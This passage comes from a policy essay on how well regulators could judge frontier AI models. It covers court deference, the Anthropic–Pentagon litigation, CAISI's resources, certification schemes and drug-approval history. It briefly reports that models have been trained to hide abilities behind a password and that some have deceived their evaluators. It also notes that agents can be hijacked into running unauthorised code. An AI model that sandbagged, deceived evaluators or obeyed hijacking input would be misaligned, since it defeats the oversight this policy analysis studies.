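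A frontier-AI regulator with a clear statutory veto could therefore expect courts to defer to its hardest forecasts but not to its view of how far its powers extend. If an agency claimed a veto under an old statute written for another purpose, courts would probably also demand clear evidence that Congress had intended such a large power. This arrangement would suit a reviewer that understands models well but might try to expand its authority. It would not guard against a reviewer that was too lenient, because courts could defer to mistaken approvals under the same rule that led the Court to defer to an optimistic forecast in *Baltimore Gas*.

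Deference also raises the question of what a regulator should do when it has no evidence either way. Vermeule's example is the US Fish and Wildlife Service's 2007 decision to stop listing Yellowstone's grizzly bears as threatened. A tree that provides some of their food was declining, and nobody knew whether the bears would cope. An appeals court found the decision arbitrary because the agency had no evidence that the population would remain stable. Vermeule objects that there was also no evidence that it wouldn't, and no affordable way to find out, but the agency still had to decide.

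The agency could monitor the bear population and restore the listing if necessary. A regulator judging a possibly dangerous model may not be able to reverse a mistake, so a legislature should specify whether the developer or the regulator loses when the evidence is missing. Otherwise the regulator will decide, and a deferential court will uphold either choice.

### Why a censor may be a biased judge

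Courts defer much less to officials who review speech. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but still convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), reasoning that because "the censor's business is to censor," a censor may care less than a court about freedom of expression.

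The Court left room for film censorship but required three safeguards. To stop a film, the censor must go to court and prove its case. Any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. In the only reported Maryland appeal that showed how long the process took, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. In the earlier example, about three weeks of delay was enough to cancel the gain from a veto.

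*Freedman* gives an institutional reason why an official might count the harm from an approval more heavily than the benefit. Officials whose job is to stop things may come to see stopping them as success. The Court offered no measurements of this effect, and officials at an agency with a different mission could give more weight to the benefit. CAISI, for example, is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

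Whether *Freedman* would apply to a veto over AI models depends on whether releasing a model is speech. Castro's comparison of models with publications has some legal support. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing encryption software, partly because the licensing system lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected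 speech.

The argument would depend partly on what the developer is doing. A developer that publishes weights is fairly close to Bernstein, who wanted other people to read and discuss his code. One that sells access to a model on its own computers is more like a service operator, and one that is still training a model hasn't yet communicated anything through it. The reason for a refusal also matters. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system that isn't based on the content of speech doesn't need *Freedman*'s safeguards. A regulator could rely on that case if it stopped a model for being able to break into computer networks, but not if it stopped one for the political opinions in its output. Stopping a model for explaining how to grow a pathogen would fall somewhere between the two.

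The answer would also change how much a regulator has to know. If the developer bore the burden of proof, the regulator would need only enough skill to recognise good evidence, whereas under *Freedman* it would have to prove the danger to a judge quickly.

### Two courts on the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 two courts reached opposite results on how far to trust the executive's judgement about a frontier developer, Anthropic. The company's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on grounds of competence, writing that the company deferred to the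 military's expertise in running operations and that its limits came from its understanding of how its own models behave and fail. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, was mainly concerned with who had the right to decide. He called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department.

Anthropic refused to yield. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company had to challenge each designation in a separate court.

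Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The government had argued, in nearly the language of *Baltimore Gas*, that the court should be at its most deferential because predicting supply-chain risk was within the government's special expertise. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its models. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. It relied instead on a loss of trust, which it attributed largely to Anthropic's public criticism. Lin held that punishing the company for that criticism violated the First Amendment.

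The way the Pentagon reached its judgement counted heavily against it. Its regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote one, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The statute also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, and he had not done so. The government's conduct didn't fit its stated fear either. Days before the designation, Hegseth had raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic to supply Claude as essential to national security, and immediately after the designation Michael told the company that a deal was "very close." Lin could therefore reject the Pentagon's appeal to expertise without claiming to know more about AI than the Pentagon did.

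The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority called for "more deference" on assessments of national security. It also read the second statute broadly. That law covers a supplier that might "manipulate" a system, which the majority took to mean any skilful control, with or without bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had been worried about deceptive and subversive acts. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk simply by enforcing contract terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive.

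The two rulings came out differently partly because the statutes are worded differently, and the one in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary." Both courts followed the pattern of *Loper Bright* by interpreting the statute themselves before asking how far to defer on the risk, but they disagreed over how much support the Pentagon's prediction needed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority," because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility. That conclusion concerns his right to decide more than the quality of his judgment.

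The D.C. Circuit had compared the costs of error more openly in April, when it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. A court that thinks one kind of mistake is much worse than the other can reasonably defer to a decision-maker it doesn't fully trust. But the court left out the effect on other developers, who might hesitate to warn the government about their own models' limits.

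Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said Claude was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that the same is true of other AI models. This argument therefore would not help a reviewer separate dangerous suppliers from safe ones. A reviewer that stopped models for being opaque would stop harmful and safe ones at the same rate, so the ratio of the two rates would be 1, while the earlier example required 4.9. The government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust, which does distinguish one company from another but is much harder for a court to check.

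In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, argues that Lin underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It doesn't explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to cut unrelated commercial ties with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' unrelated business.

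Lin could examine the Pentagon's reasoning because the lawsuit forced the government to produce its records. The government has not published the order that imposed export controls on two Anthropic models that June, or its reasons for them, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon afterwards. Outsiders can hardly assess the government's judgement without seeing those reasons.

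On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

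## How large the expertise gap is and how far it matters

When courts defer to an agency's expertise, they assume that the agency has it. An external body that reviews a frontier model usually has fewer skilled staff and less money, computing power, private information and time than the developer. A legislature can narrow most of this gap by spending more, but a bigger budget doesn't oblige a developer to share its private information.

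### Money, staff and pay

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Part of that was a loan that covered only 2025 and 2026. By November its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written while CAISI still had the loan, puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. Both budget comparisons imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

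Two organisations have estimated what CAISI would need. The Institute for Progress calculates that doing everything the White House asked of CAISI in its 2025 AI Action Plan would cost $84 million a year, and that a limited version doing basic tests on new models would cost $26 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff.

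| Testing body or proposal | Money per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI in November 2026 | $10 million |
| CAISI in fiscal year 2026 | about $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in Congress | $20 million |
| Limited CAISI (Institute for Progress) | $26 million |
| The president's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million |
| Fully equipped CAISI (Institute for Progress) | $84 million |
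| AISI, as implied by the comparisons with CAISI | $80–90 million |
| Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | $100 million |
| Enlarged centre (Federation of American Scientists) | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

Even with $84 million, CAISI would not match a frontier developer. That estimate leaves most testing of general abilities to industry, which already does it well. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as the United Kingdom does, CAISI would have $850 million.

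The Institute for Progress assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and nothing else. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimate that examining a model for a single threat can take up to a dozen auditors. With 28 people, CAISI could therefore examine about two threats at a time. In 2024 the European Commission planned for its AI Office to have more than 140 staff, but that number includes lawyers and policy specialists, and the office also does work unrelated to frontier models.

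A larger budget wouldn't automatically bring more experts into government, because it doesn't remove the limits on federal pay. Mahmood (2026) reports in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that most federal employees cannot earn a salary above $195,200, and even the senior scale stops at $250,600, while the median software engineer at AI companies earns more than $500,000. Experts who move to the government usually also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The personnel office can exempt some critical jobs from the pay limits.

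Some people take the pay cut anyway. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many observers rate CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington. CAISI has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in.

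### Computing power, information and time

The gap may be widest in computing power, where it may also matter least. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a government cluster for testing frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000, and xAI's Colossus data centre had 200,000. Testing takes far fewer chips because the tester runs a finished model instead of training one. The estimate may now be low, since testing an agent that works for hours takes more computing power than testing a chatbot's answers.

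Security is a bigger obstacle than the number of chips. Some tests require the model's weights, and a government that holds a copy has to protect it from foreign intelligence services. The Federation therefore wants a facility with no connection to outside networks. It warns that without one, the risk of theft would be too high for CAISI to host a model's weights, which would severely limit its tests.

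Developers keep much of what they know about frontier models secret from competitors, and officials rarely hear it either. The Institute for Progress describes policymakers' briefings as infrequent, general and sanitised. Access to models can also vary between agencies of the same government. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos to selected users, the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still could not use it.

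Lack of time makes the other shortages worse. A developer can study a model during months of training, while an outside tester may get it shortly before release. Running a standard set of questions is quick, but finding the limits of a model's abilities takes longer because testers have to try different tools and instructions. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, partly to learn whether it failed because the task was too hard or the test was faulty.

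### What government testers have found

Government testers have nevertheless found problems that developers thought worth reporting. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, risks and testing. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, but neither credits CAISI with finding any.

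The developers' own staff had presumably looked for such flaws already. If so, AISI found flaws that people with more money, more computing power and longer experience with the model had missed, as a useful second reviewer must. But the cards don't show what share of the remaining flaws AISI found or how often it raised false alarms, so they aren't enough to judge whether it would use a veto well.

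A system card that doesn't mention CAISI is weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, because developers choose what goes into the card and some of CAISI's work may be classified. CAISI has published useful results before. Mahmood cites its 2025 research showing that an attacker could hijack an AI agent and make it run unauthorised code, steal files and send convincing phishing messages to the victim's contacts. But in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Outsiders can no longer easily tell how good its testing is, and developers, customers and courts cannot learn from it.

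### How the gap changes from training to release

Before training, nobody knows exactly what a frontier model will be able to do. The developer can make forecasts from scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with more computing power and data, but some abilities have appeared without warning. The developer does know its own plans, such as the size of the model, the training data and the security of the data centre, but a regulator could learn most of this by having the developer fill in a form.

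The gap widens during training because the developer can test the intermediate versions. It is probably widest when the company's staff start using the model. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that public release produces evidence that a company does not control, such as user complaints, researchers' studies and press coverage. Internal use produces no such evidence, so a regulator may not know that the model exists.

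The model that staff use can also differ from the one customers later get. Companies sometimes keep a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, because refusals get in the way of research. Staff may let it change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. They may keep modifying it, so a test from three months earlier can be out of date. A regulator that examined only the public version would learn little about the risks of internal use.

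Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to start an investigation but can get it only by investigating. California's quarterly summaries partly avoid this problem, but the law provides for no independent check of them and doesn't define the "extensive" internal use that triggers some of its duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let officials demand code, data and weights. Officials would first have to know which company to ask, and could enforce the rules only once a company released its model to outsiders.

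Regulators cannot examine an internal model they don't know about, even if they hire better engineers. Requiring developers to report every internal model above a certain level of capability would cost much less than matching their expertise, and would have to come first in any case. The gap narrows again after public release, when thousands of outsiders try the model, but stopping the model does the least good at that point.

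### Questioning a model without being able to build one

Regulators may not need to know as much as developers to judge their work, although people who trust developers over regulators often assume that they do. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. An outsider can acquire interactional expertise through long conversation without doing the work.

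Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In 2006 he and one of these physicists answered the same seven questions about the field, and nine other specialists tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven were unsure, and two thought Collins was the physicist. He could have asked people who build detectors difficult questions about their work, even though he could not have built one himself.

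A regulator needs at least enough skill to ask whether the developer tested the version of the model without refusals, whether the testers tried hard to bring out the model's best performance, and why a result from an earlier model is missing from the latest report. It doesn't need to know how to train a better model. But this interactional expertise depends on regular contact with practitioners, and a regulator that only reads summaries will probably lose it as the technology changes.

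To find a flaw that the developer doesn't know about, somebody has to attack the model and see what happens, because asking good questions isn't enough. This hands-on work is different from building a model. A biologist who knows how amateurs fail to grow a virus, or a security specialist who breaks into networks, may notice a danger that the model's designers overlooked. Governments already employ such people, some of whom have access to secret intelligence about attackers.

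### Making the developer supply the evidence

A regulator doesn't have to do all of this hands-on work. If the developer bears the burden of proof, the regulator can require experiments it could not run itself, and mainly needs to recognise good evidence.

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, works out how this could apply to frontier models, mostly by adapting the way in which the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. An imaginary Federal AI Administration runs the scheme:

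1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Only models above 10^26 operations normally go on to the next step.
2. Before training, the developer applies for a training authorization. It describes the model, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of its data centres, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application.
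3. During training, the developer tests intermediate versions against its predictions. If the model is far more capable than predicted, the board can require stronger safeguards or pause the run.
4. Meanwhile, the regulator draws up a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
5. After training, the developer runs the experiments and argues from the results. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats some of the experiments itself.
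6. If the evidence is good enough, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets out the conditions under which the developer may release the model. Any other deployment is illegal.
7. After release, the two sides keep testing the model, the developer reports incidents, and officials inspect its sites.

The predictions in the second step give the developer a reason to be honest about what it expects. If it predicts too much, it pays for safeguards it doesn't need, and if it predicts too little, it risks a pause in an expensive training run. In the basic models of advice, by contrast, the agent could exaggerate without penalty. The scheme also saves time, because the two sides agree on the tests while the model is still training.

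Checking a developer's work takes less effort than doing it all again, but it has limits. Salvador suggests that the regulator repeat a sample of the experiments without telling the developer in advance which ones. Suppose a developer submits 50 experiments and the regulator repeats five at random. If the developer has falsified ten results, the sample has about a 69 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it has falsified only the most important result, the chance is 10 percent. A small regulator can therefore deter widespread fraud with random checks, but it also needs judgement to choose which of the crucial experiments to repeat.

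### What happens if no reliable test exists

The most serious objection to this scheme is that a developer may be unable to prove that a frontier model is safe, even if it is. Salvador acknowledges this. American aviation rules for commercial space launches limit the expected number of casualties to 0.0001, and engineers can calculate whether a launch meets that limit. Nobody can make a similar calculation for the risk that a model helps cause an epidemic.

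Writing the requirements is hard too. The usual method is to list the ways a model could cause harm and write a requirement for each. Aviation has thousands of such requirements, but they took decades of flights and crashes to write. People writing requirements for frontier models could overlook a danger, or assume that the worst future accident will resemble past ones. Safeguards that each work well alone could also fail in combination.

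The tests may mislead regulators. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability unless the user enters a password, so a developer could show the regulator a model that seemed harmless. In some experiments, models have deceived their evaluators without being trained to. Salvador therefore counts writing the requirements and showing that a model meets them among the scheme's deepest problems. The others include secret use of models inside the company, a fixed computing threshold that becomes less useful over time, and possible damage to America's lead in AI.

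In the earlier example, where 2 percent of the models that developers want to release are harmful, a useful reviewer had to be about five times as likely to stop a harmful model as a safe one. Suppose a test fails 80 percent of harmful models and 5 percent of safe ones. A regulator that followed the test would gain 0.160 − 0.049 = 0.111 per model, even if it didn't understand how the model works. If the test failed 20 percent of harmful models and 10 percent of safe ones, following it would lose 0.058 per model. Even a highly expert regulator could do little better with this second test unless it had other evidence.

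If no useful test exists, the burden of proof decides whether a model is released. Refusing release whenever evidence is missing would block every model, which in the example makes sense only if the harm from a harmful release is at least 49 times the benefit of a safe one. The review would become a formality if missing evidence led to approval instead. A legislature could choose something in between, such as allowing release to vetted customers while testing continues, or requiring each risk to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable.

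The lack of reliable tests doesn't favour the developer as a judge, because if nobody can show that a model is safe, the developer doesn't know whether it is either. The developer may have better hunches after months of working with the model, but it also has a stronger incentive to believe the reassuring ones. Objections to the regulator's expertise are strongest when the developer knows the answer but can't easily communicate it, and much weaker when the science has not yet produced one.

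### Who audits in nine other industries

Stein and colleagues looked for guidance in nine existing auditing systems, mostly American. They covered aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities and large online platforms, as well as cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. For each, they asked who writes the tests, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

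The study also rated each industry low, medium or high on conditions that might explain the answer. Four of these make up what it calls criticality: how uncertain the risk is, how badly outsiders could be harmed, how burdensome it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The researchers used rough measures. For instance, they judged uncertainty partly by the length of international standards and the share still in preparation, and the burden of verification by how intrusive the tests are.

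Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could do serious harm and a few companies dominated the market. Officials are heavily involved in all three steps of auditing aircraft. For radio devices, which are numerous and fairly harmless, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under official supervision. Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should take part directly in the most sensitive tests of frontier models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check companies' management and security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers.

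They also observe that officials in several industries learned to write clearer standards through years of direct access, and that private auditors then took over more of the work. This suggests that a government that delegates testing too early may never learn enough to supervise it.

The study estimates staffing by scaling up or down from other regulators according to industry revenue:

| Existing regime | Public auditing staff | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
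|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of auditors, far more than the 28 people that CAISI's budget would cover. But they concede that revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits. A developer whose revenue doubles may still release the same number of models. Their lowest and highest estimates also differ by a factor of ten or more, which leaves a legislature a wide range to choose from.

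The study's main limitation is that it describes who audits without measuring how well the audits work. It assumes that auditing tends to work when the type of auditor suits the industry. Politics and history may explain some of the pattern, and nine cases are too few to separate these causes. The rating for AI is also very uncertain. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average for AI's conditions could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, while the averages for the other nine industries range from 1.43 to 2.66. Someone who thinks frontier models are about as risky as radio devices could therefore accept the analysis and still prefer private auditors.

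### Enlarging CAISI

The simplest remedy is to expand CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would establish it in law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that some lawmakers wanted to add more money, but a House rule prevented them from exceeding a ceiling set by another committee. The Great American AI Act, which would provide $100 million, was still a discussion draft, and its sponsors had begun to move parts of it into separate bills.

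The usual objection to giving such an agency a veto is that it would be slow. Salvador's overlap between training and planning would help, as would enough staff to review several models at once. But more funding doesn't guarantee faster reviews, because an agency that fears blame for a disaster may use the extra staff to ask for more evidence.

Money doesn't guarantee influence either. CAISI played only a small part in the government's decision to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026. By contrast, AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with Britain's cybersecurity agency. A body like this can have real influence without a veto, as long as the people in power want to listen.

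CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November ABC News carried a report, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that closer ties could bring CAISI more money and attention. Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder to abolish but would not by itself stop a president from ignoring it. The House bill also asks for a study of whether to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, State and War, because Commerce's duty to promote economic growth can conflict with testing for danger.

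### Private verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act relies on private experts and gives the government the final decision. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Commerce Department would license companies called independent verification organizations. Every very large developer (more than $5 billion in revenue, according to PolicyRisk) would have to hire one.

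A verifier would do more than Illinois's auditors, who will check only compliance. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, a verifier would assess whether the developer's measures reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It could see unredacted records at any time and hire specialists for parts of the work. Private companies can also pay higher salaries than the government can.

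Because developers would choose and pay their verifiers, the bill has the same weakness as Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. The threat of losing a licence works only if the government can recognise a bad assessment. Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body could choose auditors from an approved pool, with industry fees covering some of the cost. The developer would still pay but could no longer choose the most lenient firm. This seems better than the bill's arrangement, though a shortage of qualified firms would leave the government with few to choose from.

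Sexton notes that if a verifier reported an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order restricting or suspending a model, even during development. The government could therefore veto training as well as release, but only in emergencies. The order would also cover some of the internal uses that regulators now know little about, because the verifier would already be looking at the company's records.

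The difficulty is deciding what counts as an emergency. The text in the US House of Representatives (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," which doesn't specify how likely the catastrophe must be. In the earlier example, society should stop any model with more than a 9 percent chance of serious harm. A verifier might reasonably hesitate to call a 10 percent chance impending. The Secretary would then never receive the case, or would receive it and have to decide quickly whether the verifier was right. The Secretary is a politician, so would depend heavily on CAISI's advice to decide well. Private verification therefore reduces how much testing the government has to do, but the government still needs experts.

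In early September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Like the bill on CAISI, it will lapse unless it passes before the next Congress takes office in January 2027.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator could also work inside the company. Kwon and Casper mention the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work at nuclear plants and can see monitoring data as it arrives. An evaluator at a frontier developer could follow a model from its first training plans, learn how staff use it, and notice when they give it new powers. Stein and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for the most sensitive tests, with joint teams of officials, independent experts and senior company staff.

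Embedding evaluators in AI companies would give them private information that money alone cannot buy, and the regular contact that interactional expertise depends on. But they would rely on the host company for access, explanations and perhaps a future job. After years of sharing an office with developers, they may also adopt the developers' view of which risks matter. A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can withdraw the invitation or limit what the public learns. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of the evidence in a November 2026 assessment by the independent evaluator METR.

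A law could make the evaluator less dependent on the company by guaranteeing access, a publicly funded salary and the right to report confidentially to the regulator. The government could also move evaluators between companies every year or two, although each would need time to learn the new company's systems. A regulator without a large staff may benefit most from embedding someone who understands the work well enough to know when to call in specialists.

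Mahmood proposes that industry experts serve as reservists on government technology projects, working up to 130 days a year without leaving their jobs. This would give the government current knowledge at an affordable salary cost. But if a reservist helped to judge frontier models, a conflict of interest would be hard to avoid, because the expert might have to assess a model made by their employer or a direct competitor. It would be safer for reservists to help design tests than to decide whether a particular model had passed.

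## What drug, aircraft, bank and pollution oversight shows

Other industries have tried most of the arrangements that people propose for frontier models. American drug companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a medicine. Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf, a role similar to that of an evaluator inside an AI company. Large banks estimate the risk of their loans for regulators, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hire private auditors to report on their pollution. Researchers and official inquiries have examined how well these judges did, and sometimes whether they went wrong because they knew too little or because they had a reason not to look.

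### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

In September 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received an application to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies eventually sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. FDA supervisors expected no trouble from a sleeping pill, so they gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had started work there the month before. The American manufacturer, Richardson-Merrell, could start selling the drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

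Kelsey reviewed the application with a chemist and a pharmacologist, and all three found gaps. In recollections the FDA published, she describes about thirty doctors' reports, many closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. She told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which stopped the automatic approval, and did so again each time the company sent more material. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), Merrell's staff phoned constantly, visited her office and complained to her superiors, who supported her.

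Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful and possibly permanent nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it on the phone. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that could do this to an adult within months might also harm a fetus, and asked what Merrell knew about its use in pregnancy. The company had studied only late pregnancy, was unwilling to do more studies, and offered to put a warning on the label. That November the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to babies born with missing or deformed limbs. *Thalidomide-Revisited* puts the number of affected children at more than 10,000 worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases.

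Kelsey had not predicted this and recalls being "very surprised" by the news, because her objections had been "really on theoretical grounds". Merrell had hoped to launch in time for Christmas, apparently the best season for sedatives. The case shows that a reviewer with no stake in the sale can keep a harmful drug from being approved, when the company bears the burden of proof and the reviewer can tell a study from a testimonial. It doesn't show that a regulator can out-think a company, since Merrell knew more about thalidomide than Kelsey did.

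During the 14 months that Kelsey withheld approval, patients in Europe were taking the drug, and the evidence against it came from them. A regulator that delays a new AI model may learn much less by waiting, because the model may have no users outside the company in the meantime.

The FDA could block sales of thalidomide, but much of the American harm happened before any sale. Merrell had given the FDA the names of a few dozen doctors who were testing the drug. It had sent 2.5 million tablets to about 1,000 doctors, and told some of them that they need not bother much with records. More than 20,000 Americans took the pills. Kelsey attributes ten of the births to these supplies and the rest to thalidomide from overseas. A regulator with power only over the public release of frontier models would likewise be unable to prevent harm that happened before release.

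The near disaster helped get the 1962 Drug Amendments passed, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. The amendments gave the agency more control over trials and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. They also gave reviewers 180 days instead of 60, as *Certified Safe* notes.

Frances Kelsey's famous refusal to approve thalidomide is a single case, so it is weak evidence that regulators are reliable. She would have asked the same questions about a harmless sleeping pill, and its users would have waited just as long. Nobody would have given her a medal for that delay or measured the harm it did.

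### Slow reviews and hurried ones

The harm from delayed drug approvals became a political issue as reviews grew longer. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

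Patients seem to have gained a great deal from faster access to new drugs. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that this access was worth as much as saving 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe led to the loss of at most about 56,000. By this estimate, the FDA had been too slow, and speeding it up did more good than harm.

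*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for those approved just before a deadline. But withdrawals are so rare that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, and two later papers challenged the robustness of the findings.

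Cohen, Gurun and Li's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020) found that regulators also rush when no rule requires it. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6 percent of drug approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months and before holidays. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving but not before the Lunar New Year, and the reverse was true of Asian approvals.

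Drugs approved in these surges later had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The pattern was stronger in years when a regulator had approved few drugs before December. Cohen and colleagues checked whether the December drugs were more complicated, or whether companies had timed their applications to catch tired reviewers, and found no sign of either. They roughly estimate that hurried reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year.

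That figure counts only the harm. Cohen and colleagues could not observe how many patients the same drugs helped, and they accept that if regulators are generally too cautious, a hurried review could be an improvement. Reports of side effects are also a crude measure, since a widely used drug will have more of them.

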